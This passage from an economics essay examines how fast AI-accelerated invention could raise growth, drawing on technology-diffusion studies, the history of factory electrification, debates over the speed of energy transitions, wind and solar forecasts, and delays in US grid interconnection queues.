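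For growth of 30 percent a year, the automation rate would have to reach about 21 percent, twelve times the historical average and five times that of the computer industry, the fastest in the data. The tasks left to people would halve every three or four years, compared with about every 41 years in the past. The required rate is 24 percent if σ is 0.2 and 15 percent if σ is 0.5. Bayesian Investor is therefore right to focus on the pace of automation. But reaching that pace would require both machines that can do the work and firms that install them in almost every workplace, which the forecast largely takes for granted.

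Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different objection, that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all kinds of machine together, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately. Firms also cannot aim their research at the tasks that limit their output. Coey also doubts that values estimated from the past 40 years will stay fixed, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

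Coey's point about aiming research is the most relevant to slow outcomes. A weak link is scarce and therefore expensive, so firms have good reason to look for ways around it. But they had the same reason in the past, and the 1.7 percent already includes whatever they achieved. AI would have to make this search more successful than before. Adding digital workers as a third kind of input, which Coey also suggests, would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they can do. Growth is held back by the tasks that machines cannot yet do cheaply.

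### Is a permit a task?

Bayesian Investor expects some weak links, such as energy, to remain after capable robots arrive. Conversable Economist names land, organisations and politics. Steward Creek Solar needed all four. The models represent some of them better than others.

Much of the effort behind a permit goes into surveys and reports, which engineers produce and officials read. More staff or better software gets more of this work done, as PJM found when it automated parts of its grid studies. In the models, this work is a task like any other, and cheap AI labour would speed it up.

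When an authority is free to refuse, faster review may not lead to more approvals. A county board can read a perfect application in an afternoon and still vote against the project. The closest equivalent in Jones and Tonetti's model is a task that machines can never perform. Hiring more people produces more of that task, but doubling a board's staff gives it no particular reason to approve twice as many solar farms.

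How much cheap AI work on permit applications helps depends on how the authority decides. If the law obliges it to approve every project that meets a list of requirements, better applications lead to more permits. If a board judges projects one by one and accepts 60 percent of them, doubling the number of equally good applications doubles approvals. But if residents will tolerate only five solar farms in the county, the sixth application fails whatever its quality. Permits are then in fixed supply, like land, and AI cannot increase that supply by working faster.

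The gain formula also gives the wrong value for approvals. It measures a task's importance by its cost, which makes sense when buyers in a competitive market pay what the task is worth to them, but permits aren't sold that way. If permitting cost 0.1 percent of GDP, the formula with σ = 0.5 would put the gain from infinitely productive permitting at 0.1 percent of GDP, even if missing permits were holding up projects worth many times as much. Cost shares also leave out the value of the years Steward Creek lost waiting for its grid agreement.

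For approvals, these models probably understate the benefit of removing a delay and overstate how easily cheap labour would remove it. To change a discretionary decision, AI would have to change the reasons behind it, for instance by producing a design that neighbours mind less or savings large enough to compensate them. Legislators could also limit the authority's power to refuse, but that would require a separate vote.

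## How long new technologies have taken to spread

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms start using a machine as soon as it can do a task more cheaply than a person, but real firms have often taken decades. The value of faster invention therefore depends on how the pace of adoption changes when there are more inventions to adopt.

### Three ways adoption could respond

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, separate the technology an economy uses, A, from the frontier, T, the level it would reach if every new method spread at once. In the more realistic of their two models, technology in use catches up at the rate

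dA/dt = λ(T − A)

Here λ is the share of the gap that users close each year. (It is unrelated to the λ in the ideas production function.) If a factory owner replaces 5 percent of the machines every year and always buys the newest, the average machine moves 5 percent of the way towards the frontier annually, so λ is 5 percent.

Technology in use, A, grows at the rate λ(T − A)/A, where T is the frontier and λ is the replacement rate. A wider gap means faster growth because each replacement brings a larger improvement. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, the relative gap (T − A)/A settles at g/λ, where technology in use also grows at g.

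With λ at 5 percent and frontier growth, g, at 2 percent a year, the frontier is 40 percent above the technology in use. If AI raises frontier growth to 20 percent a year, growth in the technology in use rises to about 9 percent after 5 years, 16 percent after 10 and eventually 20 percent. Pass-through, the share of a speed-up in one step that appears in the final outcome, is 41 percent after 5 years, 76 percent after 10 and complete in the long run. Meanwhile, the gap widens until the frontier is five times as high as the technology in use.

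The level of technology responds more slowly than its growth rate. After five years of faster invention, the frontier is 2.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been, but technology in use is only 20 percent higher. After ten years, the frontier is 6 times as high and technology in use about twice as high.

In Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, new technology comes into use after a fixed delay. If the delay is 17 years, people today use the frontier technology of 17 years ago. Faster invention would not affect the technology in use for the first 17 years, but would then speed up its improvement by the same amount.

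A third possibility, which they do not consider, is a fixed limit on how much improvement users can absorb each year. If users already absorb the maximum of 2 percent a year, faster invention will not raise that rate, and the gap between what has been invented and what is in use will keep growing.

| Years since invention sped up | Growth in use with proportional catch-up (λ = 5%) | With a fixed delay of 17 years | With a fixed limit of 2% |
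|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Frontier relative to technology in use, in the long run | 5 times | 30 times | Grows without end |

A limit on how many machines or power plants can be installed each year is less severe than a limit on how much each one can improve. A factory owner who replaces only one machine in twenty each year still benefits from faster invention, because each new machine is better. If a grid operator can connect only 50 power plants a year, better designs will not raise that number, but they may raise the output of each plant.

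Faster invention also makes faster adoption more valuable. Doubling λ to 10 percent eventually raises technology in use by 17 percent if the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, and by 67 percent if it grows at 20 percent. Nelson and Phelps were interested in this effect because they thought λ depended on education. American farmers with more schooling had adopted new methods earlier, probably because they could tell promising ideas from poor ones. Less educated farmers sensibly waited to see how the new methods worked for their neighbours.

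### Adoption lags over two centuries

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place or sector. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries and found an average of 45 years.

Few countries recorded when people first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later data, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. In their model, use rises steeply when a country starts to adopt a technology and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. They estimated the general shape of each technology's curve from American data, then found the starting date that best fitted the data from each other country. For steam and motor ships, first patented in the United States in 1788,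 they estimated that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

The method gave plausible and precise dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35. Many of the other dates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

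The lag between a technology's appearance and its adoption has become much shorter, falling by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that the technology appeared. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

Part of this decline appears only because the data end in 2003. The internet dates from 1983, so no country could show a lag of more than 20 years, and countries that had not adopted it by then are missing. But the decline is about as steep among technologies invented before 1950, which countries had at least half a century to adopt, so most of it is probably real.

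Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks, 23 for wind power, and 56 for solar power, counting from Bell Labs' silicon cell of 1954. Solar power was far too expensive to compete for most of that time, so its lag includes decades of research and manufacturing experience. An adoption lag can therefore include the time it takes to improve a technology, as well as people's hesitation over a finished product. Faster research could have shortened a lag like solar power's.

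### Arriving early but staying rare

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. It measures both the lag before a technology reaches a country and the intensity of use, meaning how much of the technology the country uses in the long run after allowing for its income.

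Adoption lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed, but the gap in how intensively they used technologies widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, with the trend falling from about 55 percent for a technology invented in 1820 to 33 percent for one invented in 1920. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, these adoption patterns account for three quarters of the widening income gap between the two groups since 1820.

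They did not try to explain why use diverged. Their model allows for taxes, interest groups that restrict a technology, scarce credit and missing complements, such as roads for cars. Most of these obstacles would remain even if researchers invented a better car.

Fink and colleagues find signs that the gap is closing for recent digital technologies. Their measure of fourth-generation mobile use counts everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so it reflects where companies have built masts more than how people use the networks. By this measure, developing countries appear to use the networks 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones.

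### Which pattern fits the record

Given these findings, a fixed limit describes whole economies poorly, because lags became shorter while countries adopted more technologies at once. If frontier growth has been steady at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, as Comin and Mestieri assume, λ itself would have risen.

Adoption also sped up in particular countries. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War were those that had begun adopting new technologies faster. Their study of 19 technologies in 21 countries attributed lags, where they mattered, largely to low education and a lack of openness to trade. This supports Nelson and Phelps's view that λ depends on the users as well as the technology.

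Proportional catch-up fits better, and a λ of 5 percent is a reasonable guess. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a technology converged by about 4 percent a year. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. These rates are only a rough guide to λ because they compare countries with each other rather than with the frontier.

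The exact value of λ matters less than the assumption that adoption speeds up as the gap between frontier technology and technology in use widens. In an economy with a 45-year lag and frontier growth of 2 percent, λ is about 1.4 percent, meaning that about 1.4 percent of unused improvements are adopted each year. If frontier growth jumped to 20 percent, growth in the technology in use would still reach 12 percent after ten years, because the backlog of unused improvements would be so large.

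The evidence for the proportional catch-up equation comes from a frontier growing at about 2 percent a year. If the frontier grew at 20 percent, users would eventually have to absorb ten times as much improvement every year. Buyers of a faster computer chip may hardly notice the difference, but a hospital that had to retrain its staff ten times as often might skip most of the improvements. Proportional catch-up is the best description of the past, but it could overstate how quickly users would adopt improvements after a sudden jump in invention, particularly for technologies that require people to reorganise their work.

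### Why factories waited for electricity

Electric motors required that kind of reorganisation. American factories first used them in about 1883, but in 1900 motors still provided less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that their share was about 78 percent by 1929.

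In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Everything turned all day, even when workers needed only a few machines, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The first electric factories kept this system and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

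Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that most of the benefit came from the changes unit drive made possible. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

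Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Lack of knowledge does not explain most of the delay. Manufacturers were building plants with new power systems by the late 1890s, and one of Devine's sources is a 1904 engineering discussion of individual motors for machine tools. David and Wright emphasise that the old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built larger power stations and connected wider areas. State regulation helped by freeing the utilities from town governments and making it easier for them to raise money.

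A working factory can be hard to displace even when a new one would be cheaper to run. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new one would cost $70 to run, plus $40 a day to pay for its construction. The owner keeps the old factory, since $100 is less than $110, and builds the new kind only when the old one wears out. If a better design cut the new factory's running cost to $50, the total would be $90 and the owner would replace the old factory at once. A large enough improvement can therefore raise λ, while a smaller one is adopted only as old factories wear out.

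David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to electrification combined with a change in the labor market. World War I and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages then rose, relative to other prices, to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. Redesigning factories earlier, before this change, might therefore have brought a smaller gain.

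### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make a useful technology look harmful at first. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the owner assigns 10 of them to redesign the factory. Output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 percent drop in productivity because they do not count the new layout as output. If all 100 workers then make 120 units a day, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

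American manufacturing roughly followed this path. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52 percent over the next ten years. But the fall began before factories had any electric motors, so electrification can explain only part of it.

The J-curve is a reason not to judge a technology too soon by its early productivity figures, including those for firms adopting AI. But it does not justify much confidence that productivity will rise later, because a technology whose benefits never cover the cost of reorganisation looks the same at first.

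### Profit, upfront cost and design

In a 1961 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield examined why some innovations spread faster than others, using twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of them required firms to buy expensive equipment, as Fink and colleagues note. Firms copied each other faster when an innovation was more profitable, and more slowly when it required a larger investment relative to the size of the firm. These two factors explained nearly all the variation in speed, but the close fit is less impressive than it sounds because the study had only twelve cases and used a separate baseline for each industry.

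Stephen Davies reached similar conclusions in 1979 from a study of 22 innovations in British industry. Innovations spread faster when they repaid their cost sooner. Firms took up cheap, simple equipment quickly from the start, but adoption of costly, complex equipment built up more slowly.

A technology can also spread faster when the infrastructure it needs already exists. Grubler and colleagues report that new locomotives replaced steam engines with a turnover time of 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. Both countries already had the tracks. Building the American railway network had taken 54 years by the same measure.

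Better designs could ease some of these obstacles more than others:

| Obstacle | What a better design could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Low profit for the user | Cut running costs or improve the product | Benefits that go to other people, such as cleaner air |
| High upfront cost | Use cheaper materials, or smaller units that firms can buy one at a time | Access to credit |
| Old equipment that still works | Save enough to justify early replacement, or upgrade the old equipment | Long-lived buildings and networks |
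| Lack of skills | Make the product simpler to use and repair | Time to reorganise the work |
| Trade barriers, taxes and permits | Sometimes avoid the need for a permit | Most of the obstacle |

Profitability and upfront cost are the most promising targets because engineers can work on them directly. Designs that fit existing equipment would also spread faster, but they may bring smaller benefits. When factories electrified, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was the easiest change to make, but it left most of the potential gain unused. Faster research might produce many such replacements quickly, while the designs with the largest benefits still could not spread until people rebuilt factories around them.

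## How fast energy systems have changed

Estimates of how long an energy transition takes range from one year to several centuries, largely because people count different kinds of change. Swapping a kerosene stove for a gas one, or a factory's steam engine for an electric motor, is a simple replacement, whereas a country that gives up coal has far more to rebuild. In 2016, energy scholars debated in the journal *Energy Research & Social Science* which kind is the better guide to the future.

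### Ten fast transitions

The debate began with Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016), which questioned the mainstream view that energy transitions take decades or centuries. The geographer Vaclav Smil had supported that view with global data. Coal did not supply a quarter of the world's energy until 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil reached the same share in 1953, about 90 years after the first commercial well in Pennsylvania.

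Sovacool replied with ten changes that took between 1 and 16 years. A second paper from the same year, Sovacool's *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), gives these figures:

| Place | Change | Period | Years from 1 to 25 percent of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 2004–2009 | 1 |
| Kuwait | Crude oil | 1946–1955 | 2 |
| Indonesia | Gas stoves | 2007–2010 | 3 |
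| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 1976–1981 | 3 |
| Sweden | Efficient office lighting | 1991–2000 | 7 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 1983–1998 | 8 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 1959–1971 | 10 |
| France | Nuclear power | 1974–1982 | 11 |
| Ontario | End of coal power | 2003–2014 | 11 (from 25 percent to zero) |
| United States | Air conditioning | 1947–1970 | 16 |

Most of these changes depended on government action or a new supply of fuel. Indonesia gave households a free burner and gas cylinder and cut its kerosene subsidy, and the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in about three years. Kuwait and the Netherlands had discovered giant oil and gas fields. France built 56 reactors from 1974 to 1989, with standard designs and a powerful national utility. Ontario closed its coal plants seven years after its original deadline, and spent $21 billion on cleaner power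 and $11 billion on its networks.

Air conditioning is a clear example of a better design speeding up adoption. Willis Carrier invented the modern system in 1902, but few homes had one until manufacturers began mass-producing cheap window units in 1947. People could then cool a room without moving house or replacing their heating system. Yearly sales rose from 43,000 to a million within six years.

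The ten cases are less varied than they look in the table. Together they affected almost a billion people, and more than four fifths of those people lived in households in China and Indonesia that got new stoves.

### Thresholds, stocks and flows

Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool had compared unlike things. One objection was that Sovacool measured transitions only up to 25 percent of the market, while historians usually measure to 50 percent. Grubler and colleagues therefore doubled Sovacool's times, which gave 6 to 32 years, excluding Brazil and Kuwait. The comparable range for western European economies in the twentieth century was 47 to 69 years.

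Doubling is too large a correction. On the logistic curve that Grubler and colleagues use, going from 1 to 25 percent takes ln(33)/k years and going from 1 to 50 percent takes ln(99)/k, where k is the steepness of the curve. The second period is only 1.31 times as long as the first. That factor gives a range of about 4 to 21 years, so most of the gap between the two sets of figures must have other causes.

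The difference between stocks and flows is a more serious problem. A stock is everything in use, such as all the cars on the road, and a flow is what people add or use in a year, such as new cars. In Brazil, flexible-fuel cars made up 90 percent of new sales in 2009. A year later they were only 40 percent of registered cars, and the ethanol they burned supplied 18 percent of the energy used in road transport. The sales figure alone could make the transition look finished, even though ethanol seems to have barely begun to replace oil.

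The same gap appeared with catalytic converters, which took less than a year to reach all new American cars but ten years to reach 80 percent of the fleet. A simple calculation accounts for the delay. If owners replace a share d of all cars each year, the share of the fleet with converters after t years is

1 − (1 − d)^t

Reaching 80 percent in ten years requires d to be about 15 percent. At that rate, the fleet would reach 96 percent after twenty years, close to the 98 percent it actually reached. Ordinary replacement therefore explains almost the whole delay. Cars had replaced horses early in the twentieth century with a turnover time (Δt) of 12 years, so decades of engineering progress had made little difference to how fast people replaced their vehicles.

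Grubler and colleagues also objected that many of the cases were small or late. Kuwait had only about 280,000 people. Countries that adopt a technology late can buy a proven product and copy what others have learned, so they skip most of the formative phase. In Denmark, new plants could use the pipes that already carried heat to homes from oil-fired plants. Successes also attract more study than failures. India ran many programmes to change household cooking fuels without matching the speed of China or Indonesia.

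Sovacool accepted that how fast a transition appears depends greatly on what people count. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the US energy supply, but most of that growth came between 1900 and 1925, when its share rose from 2.4 to 24 percent. Brazil's switch to flexible-fuel cars took one year counting from the start of the national programme, more than twenty from the first such car, and more than eighty from the first Brazilian engine that could run on ethanol. In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels (2016) responded to the critics by calling for separate estimates for different parts and scales of the energy system.

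By the end, the two sides' views were closer than their numbers. Grubler and colleagues agreed that particular cities, sectors and technologies can change quickly, but they expected a worldwide move to sustainable energy to take many decades. Their criticism of the comparisons is convincing, but Sovacool's cases are still useful evidence of how fast a proven device can spread when it is cheap and the government or the market strongly favours it.

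### Larger systems take longer

Grubler and colleagues compared changes of different sizes within transport, using the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Change | Turnover time, United States | Turnover time, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading railway tracks | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 years up to 1930, then 44 years |
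| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

Upgrading the tracks takes about twice as long as replacing the locomotives, and a complete transport system also needs roads, waterways, airports and communications. Grubler and colleagues note that the times were similar even though one economy was capitalist and the other centrally planned. But the railway figures are poor evidence for that point, because the Russian network reached the midpoint of its first expansion in 1890, long before central planning. The finding that larger systems take longer to change is more persuasive, since it appears in both countries.

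Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, found a similar pattern in nine technologies, including oil refineries, power stations, jet aircraft and light bulbs. The technologies that grew most relative to the energy system also took the longest to grow. Regions that adopted technologies later did so faster but usually ended up using them less. Car ownership in Japan, for example, grew over a few decades from the 1950s, but by the 1990s it was only slightly above the American level of the 1930s.

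Wilson left out solar panels and mobile phones because they were at too early a stage to fit a reliable curve. This was statistically sensible, but it removed two of the fastest-growing technologies from the sample, so the pattern may describe large machines and networks better than small, mass-produced products.

### The years before take-off

Turnover times start at 10 percent of the final level, so they leave out the formative phase. Grubler and colleagues report that Bento and Wilson measured this phase for 16 energy technologies, from the first two consecutive years of commercial sales until 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology. The phase lasted 22 years on average, although wartime demand shortened it for a few technologies.

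Research takes up part of those years, but firms also have to find suppliers, train workers, persuade investors and agree on standards. Engineers need experience with working equipment too. Wilson found that steam turbines in coal power stations rarely exceeded 200 megawatts during their first fifty years of commercial use. They then grew quickly to about 1,000 megawatts in the 1950s and 1960s. Wilson warns against pushing for much larger units before gaining enough experience with small ones.

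The economic historian Roger Fouquet has studied British energy services, such as heating, lighting and transport, over a longer period. *The slow search for solutions* (2010) covers changes between 1500 and 1920. On average, the process from innovation to widespread use took more than 100 years, of which diffusion took nearly 50. In *Historical energy transitions* (2016), Fouquet reports that the fastest change in any one sector took thirty years and that changes across all sectors took much longer. According to Chatham House, British homes took more than two centuries to move from wood to coal for heating.

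Prices explain much of this slowness. In *The Green Industrial Revolution*, Terzi and Fouquet (2023) examined 14 major energy transitions over the last thousand years. In most, a small group of buyers first paid extra for something better or different. All 14 eventually needed a lower price for the service, meaning the price of light or travel rather than of fuel.

Gas lighting became cheaper partly because of the invention of better lamps, but much of the saving came from the fuel supply. In 1830, a million lumen-hours of gas light, about as much as an old 100-watt bulb gives in a month, cost £2,700 in 2000 prices. By 1920 it cost £40, a 67-fold fall. Better lamps produced between six and seven times as much light from the same energy, so cheaper gas must account for roughly another tenfold reduction.

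Gas companies did not connect poor households until about eighty years after gas lighting began, when electricity had become a competitive threat. Electric light initially cost as much as candlelight, but theatres and wealthy homeowners bought it because it was clean and easy to switch on, and did not use up the oxygen in a room. Practically all British lighting was electric by 1960, about eighty years later.

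Fouquet adds that declining industries can delay an energy transition by resisting it. Clean energy is also held back because everyone benefits from a stable climate, so each buyer has a reason to let others pay. Governments may therefore have to support the early market for decades. Faster research could shorten that period by making clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels sooner, since people would then buy it to save money.

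### Wind and solar after take-off

Wind and solar power provide a more recent test. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) uses records from more than 200 countries. It first identifies each country's take-off, the year in which growth changed from erratic to consistent. Take-off typically came when onshore wind supplied 0.8 percent of a country's electricity, or solar 1 percent. By 2023, wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90.

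Jakhmola and colleagues then estimated how fast take-off spreads between countries. They measured how long it takes for the number of countries past take-off to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its expected maximum. Their estimates are 23 years for onshore wind and 15 for solar, both shorter than for earlier energy technologies. They suggest that modular equipment and global supply chains probably explain the faster spread. Solar is especially easy to start with because someone can buy a few panels and add more later.

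These figures measure only how quickly countries begin. A country that has just taken off still gets about 99 percent of its electricity from other sources, and its later growth may not follow a smooth S-curve. Growth often slows and then speeds up again, frequently after a change in policy, in what Jakhmola and colleagues call growth pulses. A forecaster who fits an ordinary S-curve during a slowdown may wrongly conclude that the market is nearly full.

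The final level is hard to estimate from early data, but the fastest yearly growth is more stable. On a logistic curve with final level L and steepness k, that peak rate is

G = kL/4

A technology that levels off at 20 percent of electricity with k = 0.2 has the same peak growth, one percentage point a year, as one that levels off at 40 percent with k = 0.1. The peak rate can therefore help with forecasts for the next decade or so, even when the final share is unknown.

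Jakhmola and colleagues built a model called PROLONG around this observation:

1. They simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each. Countries took off at different times and grew in one or two pulses.
2. They cut off the national records partway through and trained a machine-learning model to predict each world's later growth from them.
3. They gave the trained model the real national data and calculated a range of likely outcomes.

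PROLONG was tested by hindcasting, which means giving it only old data and checking its projections against what happened next. With data up to 2015, its central projections for 2023 were that onshore wind would supply 7.8 percent of world electricity and solar 4.8 percent. The actual shares were 7 and 5.3 percent. Extending past exponential growth would have given 13 percent for wind and 12 percent for solar, while a single S-curve would have given 5 and 1.5 percent.

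PROLONG also beat the simpler methods on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. The test is somewhat generous, though, because Jakhmola and colleagues tried several versions for each technology and kept the one that hindcast best. Its projections are as follows:

| Share of world electricity | Central projection | Middle half of projections | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, 2030 | 13.4% | 12.6–14.3% | 16.7% |
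| Solar, 2030 | 12.3% | 10.6–14.8% | 18.1% |
| Onshore wind, 2050 | 25.6% | 20.5–33.7% | 47.1% |
| Solar, 2050 | 20.8% | 14.5–28.9% | 46.5% |

At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, governments pledged to triple the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. Meeting that pledge would mean getting about 16 percent of electricity from onshore wind and 19 percent from solar. Both figures are near the 95th percentile of the model's projections, which implies roughly a one-in-twenty chance of reaching each. To reach them, the major economies would have to add wind power 1.4 to 3 times as fast as they have recently, and solar 2 to 5 times as fast.

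The central projection for solar is less reliable for 2050 than for 2030. It rises by only about one percentage point during the 2040s because the model's equation makes growth level off. Jakhmola and colleagues caution that their model does not give a firm estimate of the final level. Solar was still accelerating worldwide in their data, and the International Energy Agency's 2024 scenario based on stated government policies is above the middle half of their range.

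### Electric cars in Norway and solar panels in Pakistan

Norway has gone further than any other country in replacing petrol and diesel cars. Electric cars rose from about 12 percent of new registrations in 2014 to 89 percent in 2024 and 96 percent in 2025, according to the Norwegian Road Federation. Generous tax exemptions made them attractive, and some households that had bought one as a second car found they preferred it for everyday use.

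Even with this support, the change in new sales took ten years. The same change took less than one year for catalytic converters, because regulation left manufacturers little choice and drivers hardly noticed the difference. Electric cars had to become affordable, and drivers had to trust their range and find somewhere to charge them. Better batteries helped directly with price and range.

Only about a third of the cars on Norwegian roads were electric at the end of 2025. Norwegians buy enough new cars each year to replace about 6 percent of the fleet. Even if every new car is electric and replaces a petrol or diesel car, electric cars will need about eight more years to reach 80 percent of the fleet. A better battery could hardly increase the electric share of sales, though it might persuade some owners to replace their old cars sooner.

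Pakistan's solar boom has depended less on large power companies. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, about twice as much as in 2023, according to Chinese customs data compiled by the think tank Ember. The power stations on its grid had a combined capacity of about 46 gigawatts. Solar panels produce less electricity per gigawatt than most power stations because they depend on daylight, and importers may store some, but the increase was still large.

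Many of the buyers were households, farms and factories that wanted to avoid expensive and unreliable grid electricity. They could put panels on their own roofs or land without waiting for a new power station or transmission line. Decades of research and mass production elsewhere had already made the panels cheap, so Pakistan did not need to invent anything. Most of these buyers still need the grid or batteries after dark, so the grid remains important as solar supplies more of the country's power.

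### What faster invention could change

Research has helped remove some of the old obstacles. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, and the cost from new onshore wind farms fell by 70 percent, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Battery packs for electric cars became 86 percent cheaper between 2013 and 2024. Part of these savings came from manufacturers, who learned by making more of each product and building larger factories. Modular designs made that learning easier and let customers start with a small purchase.

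Other delays have changed much less. Car owners still keep working vehicles for years, and builders need time to extend networks. Large wind and solar farms need land and official approval, and cheaper panels don't remove either need. Jakhmola and colleagues conclude that better technology alone will not speed up change enough to meet strict climate targets, and that governments would have to make an extraordinary effort.

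That conclusion rests on the kinds of technological progress seen so far. PROLONG projects from past growth, so it includes the effects of past research but cannot represent a sudden jump to superhuman research speed. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture abrupt breaks with the past. An outcome above its 95th percentile would therefore be surprising if historical patterns continued, but not necessarily impossible.

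An older forecast shows how such limits can fail. In 2010 the energy analyst Peter Lund estimated that wind could supply more than 25 percent of the world's electricity, and solar 15 percent, by 2050 at the earliest, as Sovacool reports. PROLONG's central projection for wind is almost the same, but its projection for solar passes 15 percent in the 2030s. Past transitions were a good guide to wind, which needs large machines and suitable sites, but relying on them seems to have made the forecast too pessimistic for solar, a small, mass-produced technology whose price fell very quickly.

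Faster research could save the most time in the formative phase. Suppose a technology spends 22 years reaching 2.5 percent of its users and then spreads along a logistic curve with a turnover time of 30 years. It would take another 40 years to reach 90 percent, for a total of 62 years. If AI cut the formative phase to two years, the total would fall to 42 years, a speed-up of 1.48. With a turnover time of 12 years, the same cut would reduce the total from 38 years to 18, a speed-up of 2.1.

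Two years is an optimistic assumption, since AI would have to replace most of the experience that engineers now get from building and running early versions. Simulations might replace that experience sooner for a solar cell or a battery than for a nuclear reactor. Even so, the calculation suggests that faster research would help most with products that can spread quickly once they are ready, which tend to be small and to work with existing infrastructure.

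AI might shorten the later years too, if it made new equipment so much better that people discarded working equipment. If car owners replaced 30 percent of the fleet each year instead of 15, a feature found in every new car would reach 80 percent of the fleet in four and a half years instead of ten. Manufacturers would have to build twice as many cars each year, and they would need far fewer factories once people returned to replacing cars at the normal rate. Investors might hesitate to pay for factories that would be needed for only a few years.

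## How long power projects wait for a grid connection

Unlike a rooftop panel in Pakistan, a large American solar farm has to join the interconnection queue, the list of power projects waiting for study and approval to connect to the grid. Steward Creek Solar spent six years in the queue. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up the engineering studies that grid operators carry out for every project, but the time saved depends on what else happens during the wait.

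### From request to operation

A project usually goes through six steps:

1. Application: the developer secures land, pays a deposit and asks to connect at a particular place.
2. Impact studies: engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and look for equipment that it would overload.
3. Cost allocation: the grid operator estimates the cost of new equipment and divides shared upgrades among the projects that need them.
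4. Agreement: the developer signs a contract accepting these costs, or withdraws.
5. Network upgrades: the local utility strengthens its lines and substations.
6. Construction: the developer builds the plant, connects it and starts to supply power.

Developers often can't predict what a connection will cost. *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses 7,492 studies of projects that applied to PJM between 2008 and 2020. The median cost was $50,000 per megawatt, but a tenth of projects faced more than $400,000, roughly a quarter of the cost of installing a wind or solar farm. Similar projects could receive very different estimates, and high estimates led developers to withdraw.

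One withdrawal can affect every other project in the group. Suppose ten solar farms split the cost of a $50 million grid upgrade, at $5 million each. If three withdraw, the other seven owe about $7.1 million each, and the higher price may drive out another. The withdrawals may also make the upgrade unnecessary. *What cluster restudies actually cost developers, and how to avoid triggering them*, by the consultancy E Source, explains that they may also bring back a problem that one of the departed projects would have relieved. The operator then has to study the remaining projects again. Deciding whether to restudy them also takes time. In June 2026 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the Pacific Northwest, announced in *Delay in Determination of Restudy* that it needed until mid-July to decide because so many changes had followed its first study.

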